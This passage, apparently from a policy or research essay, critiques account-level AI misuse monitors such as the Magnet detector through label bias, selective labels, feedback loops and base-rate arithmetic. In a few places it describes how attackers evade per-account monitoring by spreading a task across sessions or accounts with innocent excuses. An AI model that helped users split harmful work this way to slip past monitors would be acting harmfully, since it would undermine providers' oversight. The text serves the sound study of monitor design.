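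The providers' own systems may do better than any of these research designs, but we can't easily check. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) write in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that they had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitors and knew of no public evaluation of them.

### Scoring capability or intent

Isak and Dressman think a monitor should track what a user has obtained separately from what the user seems to want. People can lie about their reasons, and a thief loses nothing by claiming to be a student. It's much harder to hide what they obtained, since the thief needs a fake login page that works. If the AI has produced one, a monitor can find it in the output, whatever reason the user gave.

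A capability record could also benefit honest users. Someone who writes angrily about a former employer, or asks whether a poisoner in a thriller would get caught, adds nothing to the record unless the AI gives them something usable. The provider doesn't have to decide whether the person is sincere.

An account risk score is supposed to rank users by how likely they are to misuse the system, and capability alone is a poor guide to that. Of the two people described at the start, one was hired to find security holes and the other is planning a break-in. Both end up with programs that prove a flaw is real, and the hired tester may have more of them because she does this every week. She differs from the attacker in having her client's permission, which doesn't appear in the AI's output.

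A score based on capability can also miss people a provider has good reason to worry about. Isak and Dressman used failed attacks as harmless examples, which makes sense if the score is meant to measure what the user has obtained. But someone who has tried and failed five times to build a phishing kit is surely more likely to misuse the system than the average user, and Magnet may give them a low score until they succeed.

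Isak and Dressman suggest keeping the capability and intent signals separate so that a provider can adjust each one and combine them. That seems sensible. For example, a capability flag could prompt a closer look, and evidence of intent, such as a named victim or a signed testing contract, could then determine what happens next. But they tested only the capability signal, so we don't know how much combining the two would help.

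### When the record never shrinks

Isak and Dressman made Magnet's record permanent on purpose, because a patient attacker may spread the work over months. But an innocent professional's record grows too. One of their examples of a listed capability is "chemical synthesis instructions", which an industrial chemist might get every week. A novelist's record grows when she gets a convincing scam email for a chapter. A penetration tester may build one part of an attack for each of five clients, and Magnet combines the parts even though she never does.

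A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose again that an attack needs five capabilities and the provider flags anyone with four. In each session, a professional has a 1% chance of obtaining each capability through ordinary work, independently of the others. A casual user has a 0.01% chance.

| Sessions so far | Chance of a flag, professional | Chance of a flag, casual user |
|---|---|---|
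| 20 | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 100 | 40% | practically zero |
| 300 | 98% | about 4 in a million |

Real work comes in projects, so the chances aren't independent and the exact figures don't mean much. But a record that only grows will still eventually flag anyone whose work occasionally involves every item on a list. Magnet also flags a user who matches any one of its lists, so each new list that experts write gives a busy professional another chance of being flagged.

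A provider could let capabilities expire from an account's record after, say, six months. That would help the novelist, who needed a scam email once, but not the chemist, who renews hers every week. It would also help an attacker willing to wait. The provider could also count capabilities together only if they seem to belong to the same project or have the same target. This would fix the penetration tester's problem if the monitor can tell her clients apart.

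The most promising remedy is probably to let a reviewer mark items as explained, so that they no longer count. If the tester shows her contracts once, she shouldn't have to show them again each time the total reaches four. Reviews take staff time, and a skilled liar could get items cleared too.

### When several people use one account

All of these calculations assume that an account belongs to one person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way a provider groups requests can split one attacker's work between records or merge unrelated users into one record, which can make their harmless requests look harmful. The simplest case of merging is colleagues who share a login to save money. If one builds websites, another sends marketing emails and a third tests security, their joint record may look like one person's work on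 a phishing kit.

Resale does the same thing on a larger scale. In *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), the identity-management company Okta describes sellers who offer access to leading models at 70% to 90% below the normal price. One seller had nearly 900 active users and, according to Okta, sent each request through one of a pool of accounts without showing the customer which. An account in such a pool can therefore contain requests from many strangers, and may hold only some of each customer's requests.

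Many of these customers may only want a lower price or access from an unsupported country. The provider can fairly close the account for breaking its terms, but it shouldn't count everyone who uses it as a misuser.

Stolen access is worse for the account's owner, who may not know that anyone else is using the account. Thieves often don't need a password, because they can copy a session token, which keeps someone logged in, or an API key, which lets a program use the account. In data stolen from 5,871 infected machines, Okta found thousands of valid session tokens for AI providers and other technology companies. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he hadn't authorized.

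When an account is stolen, the thief's requests also go into the owner's record. If that record permanently combines evidence from every conversation, changing the password stops the thief from adding entries but doesn't remove the old ones. The provider would have to work out which sessions were the thief's and recalculate the record without them. This may be difficult, since Kirk warns that criminals' use of stolen accounts makes it far harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

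### Business customers and safety identifiers

OpenAI may cut off a whole business if it can't tell the business's end users apart, so one person's misuse can cause thousands of others to lose the service.

Safety identifiers, the labels that let OpenAI act against one end user alone, are meant to prevent this. The business gives each end user a fixed code and attaches it to that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how businesses that reach models through Vercel's service can pass such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

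Giving each user a code takes little effort and could spare many innocent people, but it depends on the business, because OpenAI recommends the codes without requiring them. A business also has to send the same code separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, because codes don't carry over. If it forgets, one person ends up with two records. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session, so a returning visitor may start with a clean record. Even with codes, OpenAI says that repeated violations can lead to the whole organization losing access.

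Being able to tell users apart doesn't guarantee that a provider will treat them separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the company Belo at once. The notice didn't say which rule anyone had broken. Access came back after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension was a false positive. It's hard to believe that Anthropic had separate evidence against 60 employees, who lost their conversation histories and the tools they used every day because of where they worked.

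### Linking accounts

Providers have good reason to link accounts, because anyone who knows that a provider scores each account separately can open several. In tests by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through identifiers that are harder to get in large numbers than user names, such as payment cards, login tokens, internet addresses and device fingerprints (technical details that together can identify a particular computer or phone).

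None of these identifies a person reliably. A family may share a card and a laptop, and thousands of students at a university may share a few internet addresses. Okta notes that criminals can also route their traffic through ordinary home connections, which makes it risky to block an address. Identity checks are stronger evidence. Okta reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for government ID and a live selfie. But a check at sign-up can't show who is using the account six months later.

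When a link is wrong, or joins people who merely live together, a mistake about one account can spread to the others. Suppose a provider wrongly flags 2% of innocent accounts and closes each flagged account along with every account linked to it. If innocent accounts come in linked groups of five and the errors are independent, an innocent account's chance of being closed rises from 2% to almost 10%.

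Pooling evidence from linked accounts can cause a false flag even when no single account would have triggered one. For example, a chemistry teacher, her husband who runs a mailing list, and their daughter who is learning to build websites might all pay with the same card. Each has an unremarkable record, but their combined record may cross a threshold. A provider can limit the damage by treating a shared card or other link only as a reason to look more closely, and by requiring separate evidence about each account before restricting it.

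The provider should also keep a record of which restrictions came from which links. If the teacher wins an appeal, the provider can use that record to find and restore her husband's and daughter's accounts too. Otherwise each of them has to appeal separately and may have to explain someone else's conversations.

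## What the score is trained to predict

A developer who trains or tests an account score needs a set of past accounts, each already labelled as belonging to a misuser or an innocent user. If reviewers have wrongly labelled a crime novelist as a misuser, the developer will train the score to flag people who write like her, and a test that uses the same labels will count those flags as correct.

Criminologists have long worked with doubtful labels. Judges and parole boards want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but their tools predict a new arrest or conviction, because that is what the records contain. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varies widely by type of offence and location. A tool trained on arrests can therefore greatly underestimate the risk some people pose, and the paper gives sex offenders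 as an example.

The labels for AI misuse are probably worse than criminal convictions, which at least follow a hearing about something that happened in the world. An account's label usually records a judgment, by a reviewer or another model, that a conversation broke the provider's policy. That judgment can be correct without showing whether the user caused or intended harm.

What the score predicts also depends on the question reviewers are asked. Whether a reply contains code that exploits a flaw is a question of fact, but whether the user broke a rule by asking for it depends on the rule and the circumstances. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns that developers tend to assume a model trained on factual labels can support judgements about rule-breaking.

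Mariaccia and colleagues labeled the prompts in their test of misuse detectors more carefully than most researchers do. They drew their categories of harm partly from OpenAI's usage policies, had GPT-4 sort 990 prompts into benign, borderline and harmful, and then had two AI safety experts review the results. But the labels can still be doubtful, as the category "expert advice" shows. GPT-4 recognized all the harmful prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but only 30% of those about expert advice, and none of the 12 systems they tested scored above 47% in that category. The systems may have missed real dangers, or they may have correctly treated many of these prompts as harmless even though a policy restricts them.

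### When health costs stood in for illness

The clearest measured case of a wrong label comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score used to pick patients for extra care, such as visits from dedicated nurses. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the score to predict how much each patient's care would cost. This seemed reasonable because sick people's care generally costs more.

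The score predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of enrolment would have raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

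Obermeyer and colleagues found this because they had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Checking the score against its own label could not have revealed it. They then worked with the manufacturer to train a new version to predict a mix of health and cost. The new version used the same inputs and training method, and on the manufacturer's national data it removed 84% of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score.

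An account score could go wrong in the same way. If reviewers confirm 90% of flags, the provider has learned that the score predicts reviewers' verdicts well. But if reviewers tend to mistake security testing for crime, a score that predicts their verdicts better will repeat the mistake more reliably. The provider would need something like the blood tests: evidence about users that doesn't come from the same reviewers reading the same text.

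Adding more data about each user won't necessarily help either. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost, one on all the available information and the other only on current health. The model with less information found more of the high-need patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending and demographics helped predict cost but made the predictions track illness less closely.

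If a provider's reviewers are harsher on users from one country, adding the user's country to the score would make it better at predicting the reviewers' verdicts but probably worse at finding misusers. Adding the country would generally do no harm if the reviewers' errors were random.

### How a wrong ban becomes a success

Banning an account also prevents the provider from gathering evidence that could have shown the ban was wrong. The invented provider from the first section has 10,000 accounts and 100 misusers. Its score flags 278 accounts, 80 belonging to misusers and 198 to innocent users. Suppose the provider bans all 278 and records each as a case of misuse, and later discovers ten of the 20 misusers it missed.

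| | What is true | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers among the banned accounts | 80 | 278 |
| Misusers the score missed | 20 | 10 |
| Precision | 29% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 97% |

The records make a mediocre score look almost perfect. Neither the 198 innocent users nor the 80 misusers could do anything harmful on a closed account, so the absence of harm after the ban doesn't show who was innocent. If the provider trains its next score on these records, 69% of its examples of misusers will be innocent.

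Human review helps only as far as reviewers can tell wrong bans from right ones. If they reversed half of the wrong bans and none of the right ones, the provider would measure a precision of 64%, still more than twice the true figure. Successful appeals would correct some of the remaining wrong labels, but not those of users who never appeal.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the core difficulty in testing AI systems meant to improve on human decisions, since the test data come from those same decisions.

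### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers have made the most progress on this problem in the American bail system, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could make this decision better than judges. But only released defendants can commit a crime or miss their court date, so nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done if released.

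The outcomes of released defendants may not show what jailed defendants with similar records would have done if released, because judges see things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court or whether his family turns up. The jailed defendants may have been more dangerous than released defendants with the same records. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), deals with this combination of missing outcomes and unrecorded information.

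The researchers get around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 similar defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 went on to commit crimes, so they can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest and treat them as if they had been jailed. If eight of the remaining 80 committed crimes, compared with 12 of the 80 released by the strict judge, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing the ten extra people to jail.

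This works only if the two judges get similar cases. It also gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so researchers can test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judge but not one that would release people whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating the experts' decision as the right answer in cases where they nearly always agree, if there is good reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. A provider could probably do this for users who openly ask for ransomware to use on a hospital. It would be a bad idea for users who merely sound like hackers, because all the reviewers may be making the same mistake.

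*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) later used related methods to study judges who could overrule an algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. So researchers can learn a good deal about decisions whose outcomes are partly hidden, provided that different people decide similar cases differently.

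### Could providers leave some flagged accounts open?

A provider that bans every account above a fixed threshold can't compare strict and lenient decisions, because it treats all those accounts the same way. If people make the final decision, the provider could assign flagged accounts to reviewers at random and compare what happens under strict and lenient reviewers. This adds little risk, since the reviewers would have made those decisions anyway.

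With an automated threshold, the provider would have to create the variation itself. The simplest way is a random holdout, in which it leaves a small random share of flagged accounts open and watches what their users do. If the invented provider held out 10% of its 278 flagged accounts, it would have about 28 to study and would expect about eight of them to belong to misusers. With so few accounts, its estimate of the precision could easily fall anywhere between 12% and 46%. It would have to repeat the test for months to get a useful answer, leaving misusers active the whole time.

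How bad it is to leave suspected users online for an experiment depends on what they might do. Leaving eight suspected spammers online for another two weeks is a nuisance, but doing the same with people suspected of building a biological weapon would be indefensible. Doing it with people suspected of hacking with a model like Astra would be almost as hard to defend. Even in milder cases, a provider would struggle to explain to a victim that it had suspected the attacker but left them alone for an experiment.

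A safer version would still block individual harmful replies and withhold only the action against the account. The provider could also start with its mildest measures, for example by lifting extra checks early for a random tenth of the accounts under them. If those users then misuse the service no more than average, the checks were probably unnecessary for most of them.

Another option is to delay action for everyone. Waiting two weeks before a ban would give time to see whether a suspicious user names a target or turns out to be finishing a university course. But an attacker may need only a day, and two weeks without a suspicious message don't show that a user is innocent, because he may have got what he wanted and left.

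Holdouts have that last problem too. They show what users type after a flag but not what they do with the answers, and a reviewer still has to judge whether the later messages amount to misuse. A holdout can therefore supply the missing outcomes without correcting a bad label. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly argues that ordinary medical records alone are not enough to tell whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It recommends bringing in domain experts and sometimes running a planned experiment.

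### Closer watching finds more violations

The labels discussed so far come from a single round of decisions. When a provider uses them to decide whom to watch next, early errors can grow.

The best-known example comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using a system called PredPol to look for drug crime. They estimated where drug users lived from public health surveys and compared this with police records. The simulated system repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). When officers found crime there, their arrests were added to the data, so the system predicted more crime in the same places.

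*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove why this happens. An urn contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their one officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour, which makes them more likely to send the officer there again.

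If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. The police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the police will eventually send almost every patrol to B.

Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's figures for two parts of Oakland. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the first area (609) as in the second (7), though estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have spent 61% of their time in the first area, but the model sent them there 100% of the time.

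Reports from residents don't depend on where the police go, so they reduce the problem, but they don't remove it. Suppose the chances of finding a crime are 10% in A and 30% in B, so that B should get 75% of patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 82%.

Their remedy is to discount what the police find in places they visit often. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the police throw away 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, the patrols then settled close to the right shares. The proof assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may fail otherwise. All of these results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show how a feedback loop can arise but not how large it is in any real city.

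An AI provider that watches flagged accounts more closely could create the same kind of loop. Suppose two equally honest security testers each send ten borderline messages a month. Each message has a 10% chance of being flagged under ordinary monitoring and a 50% chance under extra monitoring. An account with three or more flags in a month gets extra monitoring the next month.

In any month, a tester under ordinary monitoring has a 7% chance of getting three flags. A tester already under extra monitoring has about a 95% chance of staying there each month. Even if neither tester's work changes, each would spend more than half her time under extra monitoring in the long run, and at any given moment one might look like a repeat offender while the other looks like a model customer.

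The rates in this example are invented, and the loop itself is so far an inference. It could start because OpenAI extends the period of extra checks when it finds new risky activity. But the company's fast classifiers already run on every conversation, so it knows much more about unflagged accounts than police know about a neighbourhood they never visit. The loop depends on whether the extra checks and reviews find violations that ordinary monitoring would have missed. OpenAI could measure this by comparing the two on the same accounts, but there don't seem to be any public figures.

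Including how closely the provider watched each account as an input could make the score worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but probably committed fewer crimes. Similarly, suppose two accounts each have three flags. If ordinary monitoring catches one in ten of the first user's violations and extra monitoring catches one in two of the second's, the first user committed about 30 violations and the second about six. A score trained to predict future flags may still rate the second user as riskier, because extra monitoring will produce more flags.

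The simplest fix is for the provider to count only the flags that ordinary monitoring would have raised when it decides whether an account needs another month of extra monitoring. This would hold both testers to the same standard. The provider could also give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on whom it watches, such as a report from a company that has just suffered an attack. It can still use everything it finds to block a dangerous reply or investigate a threat.

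### How researchers label misuse

Researchers outside the big providers can't observe real misusers over time, so they usually have to create their own examples. The resulting labels are clear and cheap, but it isn't obvious what they measure.

In Isak and Dressman's test of Magnet, AI agents played the attackers. They followed scripts written by an expert, with five steps for phishing and three for the petrol bomb, and gave an innocent excuse at each step. The 168 attacks therefore probably resemble one another more than 168 real attacks would. Real attackers might change their minds, get bored, ask about something unrelated partway through or find a better method online.

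GPT-4.1 then decided which attacks had succeeded. It scored the phishing attempts out of eight, and Isak and Dressman counted four points as a success. A login page earns one point, and so do the organization's logo, a working form, and the absence of any "demo" label. An honest web developer who built a login page for a client would get all four without writing an email, so the success label doesn't show that someone is a phisher.

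The judge also awarded points for things that didn't exist. In the phishing runs, GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or an email, yet the judge gave it the point for a page without a "demo" label in about 22% of runs, and the same for the email. Two points are not enough for a success, so these errors alone didn't cause any run to be wrongly counted as a successful attack, but they do suggest that someone should check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. Isak and Dressman used a different model for detection, which makes the detector and the judge less likely to make the same mistakes, though two language models may still misread a conversation in the same way.

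The harmless examples are also hard to trust, because failed attacks counted as harmless. Two runs of the same script could get opposite labels if the AI refused in one and helped in the other.

Most people in the WildChat logs were surely harmless, but some may well have wanted help with fraud or worse. If a detector correctly flags one of these users, that counts as a false positive in the test. A few wrong labels would matter, because Magnet flagged only about six of the 168 scenarios labeled harmless. If three of those six were real misuse, its actual false positive rate would be about half the measured rate.

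These tests are useful for comparing detectors on the same scripted attacks, but we can't use the percentages to estimate how many of a provider's flagged users mean harm. To estimate that, researchers would at least need to include honest users doing the same tasks as the attackers, such as a developer who builds the login page and writes the password-reset email for a real client.

Providers already have some of the users they would need to test a score. OpenAI has vetted the members of its trusted access programme, so it has evidence of their purposes from outside their conversations. It could run its score on their accounts as if it had never vetted them, and count how many it would have restricted. Vetted testers may be more careful than those who never applied, and a few may have lied to get in. But if the score flagged a third of them, OpenAI would have good reason to doubt the score's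 flags on others who do similar work.

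## Why rare misuse makes most flags wrong

Most of a provider's flags might be wrong even if it corrected every label in its records and measured its score's accuracy perfectly. When misuse is rare, a small error rate among many innocent users can easily produce more flags than a high detection rate among a few misusers.

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of N accounts, bN belong to misusers, and the score flags rbN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N accounts are innocent, and the score flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

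precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is right = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first term gives the odds that an account belongs to a misuser before anyone looks at the score. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the score flags a misuser than an innocent user. For the invented provider in the first section, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the ratio is 40. At a base rate of 1%, a flag therefore raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 40 to 99, which is the 29% precision found there. The same score does much worse as misuse becomes rarer:

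| Share of accounts that belong to misusers | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

Recall, the false positive rate and the AUC are the same in every row. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate must be about as low as recall times the base rate. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, a score with 80% recall can flag only about 1 in 12,500 innocent accounts.

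*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) brought this argument to psychological testing. Clinicians were using test scores to decide on diagnoses and treatment, but a clinician can often be right just by predicting the most common outcome. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. This was difficult or impossible to check for most published tests, partly because researchers "virtually never reported" base rates.

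When the outcome is rare, a score meets this standard only if more than half of its flags are right, because each correct flag removes one error compared with flagging no one, and each wrong flag adds one. The standard treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but a provider might reasonably accept several false alarms to stop one serious attack.

### What Magnet's error rates imply

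The same arithmetic works for the three detectors that Isak and Dressman tested, which appear to have wrongly flagged three, seven and six of 168 harmless scenarios. The table applies the detectors' error rates to a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. The table's figures are calculated from the published rates, and Isak and Dressman did not report them.

| Detector | F1 in the balanced test | Misusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
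|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 61.0% | 45 | about 17,900 | 0.25% |
| Compression | 81.8% | 72 | about 41,700 | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 84.0% | 75 | about 35,700 | 0.21% |

All three had a precision of around 95% in the test. Here, Magnet flags about 476 innocent users for every misuser.

Recalculating F1 for the million accounts also moves the per-session detector from last place to first, because F1 depends mostly on precision at this base rate. Magnet still catches 30 more misusers, but it flags about 17,900 more innocent users, almost 600 for each extra misuser. Which is the better choice depends on what the provider does to the innocent users it flags.

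We shouldn't put much weight on these exact figures, because they depend on three, six and seven mistakes. Six errors in 168 are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 1.3% to 7.6%, so Magnet's precision could be from 0.1% to 0.6%. The range for the per-session detector is wider, from about 0.1% to 1.2%. If it had wrongly flagged one more harmless scenario, its precision would have been 0.19%, below Magnet's, so we can't tell from this test which of the two has the higher precision.

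Even if Magnet flagged none of 168 harmless scenarios, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%. To be reasonably confident that half of its flags would be right at this base rate, one would need to run it on about 40,000 innocent accounts with no false positives.

Precision also depends on which innocent accounts are used to test a detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. It found that precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare the attacks were. Several detectors flagged harmless cases chosen to be difficult more often than ordinary ones.

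One detector in that study had an AUC of 0.879. But with attacks making up 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision fell to 0.4%. A second detector ranked cases better, with an AUC of 0.936, but its precision was only 24% at the 2% rate. In the main comparison, only a simple detector based on word frequencies kept its precision above 50%.

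Rankings have also reversed in the detection of AI-generated images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector with an ensemble, which combines several. The main results favored the ensemble, but at a base rate of 1%, the single detector had a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

One remedy is to build tests that look more like real traffic. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, includes test sets in which 5% to 0.05% of the sites are phishing. All four models tested did worse as the share fell. A benchmark for account scores could do the same, though it would need many more innocent accounts than Magnet's test had.

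### Predicting violence and suicide

Psychiatry has tested scores for rare outcomes on far more people. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. It covered nine widely used tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and Static-99, and counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. About 24% of the people in the samples offended over an average of four years.

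The tools for predicting violence flagged 92% of the people who went on to be violent, but also 64% of those who didn't. In the median sample, 41% of the people flagged were later violent. The figure was 23% for sexual offending and 52% for crime in general. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

These figures come from groups in which violence was common, with a median base rate of 32%. Putting that rate into the formula gives a precision of 40%, very close to what the studies found. If only 1% of people were violent, tools with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 1.4%. Fazel and colleagues expected precision to be lower in groups where violence is less common, such as general psychiatric patients.

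They were more positive about using the tools to identify low-risk people, since 91% of those rated low risk were not violent. This use would help a provider little if misuse is very rare, because almost every account is low risk anyway.

Newer research on violence hasn't changed these conclusions much. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. The combined AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. Only nine studies reported measures such as recall or precision, and their precision for violent reoffending ranged from 30% to 74%. That range is hard to interpret because the studies followed people for very different lengths of time and 49 of the 50 had a high risk of bias. Most of the other 41 studies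 reported only an AUC, so a hospital couldn't use them to work out how many of its flags would be wrong, which is much the same complaint Meehl and Rosen made in 1955.

Suicide, like serious AI misuse, is rare, even among patients. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy of 0.80 or above, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or less.

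Machine learning applied to larger sets of medical records does not appear to have solved this problem in suicide prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records. In the cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and about 5% of those who did not. At a base rate of 0.7%, that gave a precision of 6%. An earlier review, *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues), found a precision of 5.5% for the older risk scales. The two reviews cover different groups of patients, so this isn't a direct comparison, but Spittal and colleagues also judged the new algorithms no better than the old scales.

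Their review shows how a study's design can hide the problem. Some studies compare people who harmed themselves with a group, often of similar size, who did not. In a Turkish study of this kind, almost half of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the algorithm had a precision of 84%. A South Korean algorithm predicted suicide among 111,843 people from the general population, about 0.1% of whom died that way, and its precision was 0.3%. The Turkish algorithm separated its two groups better, with a likelihood ratio of 6.2 compared with 3.1. Yet at the Korean base rate, even a ratio of 6.2 would give a precision of only about 0.6%. Magnet's balanced set of scenarios has the same design as the Turkish study.

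Selecting the two groups separately may also make the score itself look better. For self-harm, studies that did this had a combined AUC of 0.93 and recall of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in cohort studies. Studies with separately selected groups often compare very ill patients with healthy people and leave out the difficult cases in between. A test that compares scripted attackers with ordinary chatbot users probably has the same weakness.

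Screening travellers for terrorists is an even more extreme case. If one airline passenger in a million were planning an attack, and a score flagged 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, only about one flag in 10,000 would be right. The score's developer would also have very few past attackers to learn from, and would struggle to verify the 99% figure. Airports still have good reason to scan every bag, because a scanner looks for an object, which staff can check for by opening the bag. Most passengers whose bags set off the scanner lose only a few minutes.

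### How common is misuse?

One misuser in 10,000 accounts is an assumption, and we can't work out the real number from ban counts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation and similar attacks, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because the exact rate is rarely known. With the true and false positive rates from its test, Magnet's precision would be 17.5% if 1 account in 100 belonged to a misuser, 2% at 1 in 1,000 and 0.02% at 1 in 100,000.

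A provider can't infer the base rate from the number of flags alone either. Say Magnet flags 3.6% of all accounts. If its true false positive rate is also 3.6%, there may be no misusers at all. If the false positive rate is 1.3%, at the low end of what the test allows, about 3% of accounts belong to misusers. Only the second case would justify a large investigations team.

The provider could instead pick accounts at random and have experts read them. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would have a 37% chance of containing no misusers. The experts also make mistakes, which cause the same problem here as in flagging when misuse is this rare. If they wrongly judged 1 innocent user in 1,000 to be a misuser, they would report about ten false cases for every real one, and the provider would overestimate misuse roughly tenfold.

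The base rate also depends on the period the score covers. Spittal and colleagues put the risk of self-harm at 6.5% in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. A test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a precision of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks. A provider deciding whether to suspend someone for a week should care mainly about misuse during that week, which has a lower base rate than misuse over a year.

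### How much a second test helps

A sensible provider would use a flag from a detector like Magnet to choose which accounts to examine more closely, and almost nobody proposes banning every flagged user. Suppose the provider runs a second test on the flagged accounts, with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate, and errors independent of Magnet's. Among the million accounts, Magnet flags 75 misusers and 35,700 innocent users. The second test would also flag about 68 of those misusers and about 357 of those innocent users, raising precision from 0.21% to about 16%.

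A third, equally accurate and independent test would raise precision to 94%, but the three tests together would catch only 61% of misusers. If providers had several independent sources of evidence, rare misuse would be much less of an obstacle than it appears from Magnet's 0.21%.

A second test that is independent of Magnet is hard to get, though. Magnet's false flags will probably fall mostly on people who do dual-use work for a living, and a second test based on the same conversations may well flag them too. Its false positive rate could be 1% among innocent users in general but much higher among those Magnet has already flagged. The next table varies only the rate among those already flagged and keeps the second test's recall at 90%.

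| Chance that the second test flags an innocent user whom Magnet flagged | Innocent users left | Precision after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | about 360 | 16% |
| 5% | about 1,800 | 3.6% |
| 10% | about 3,600 | 1.9% |
| 28% | about 10,000 | 0.7% |

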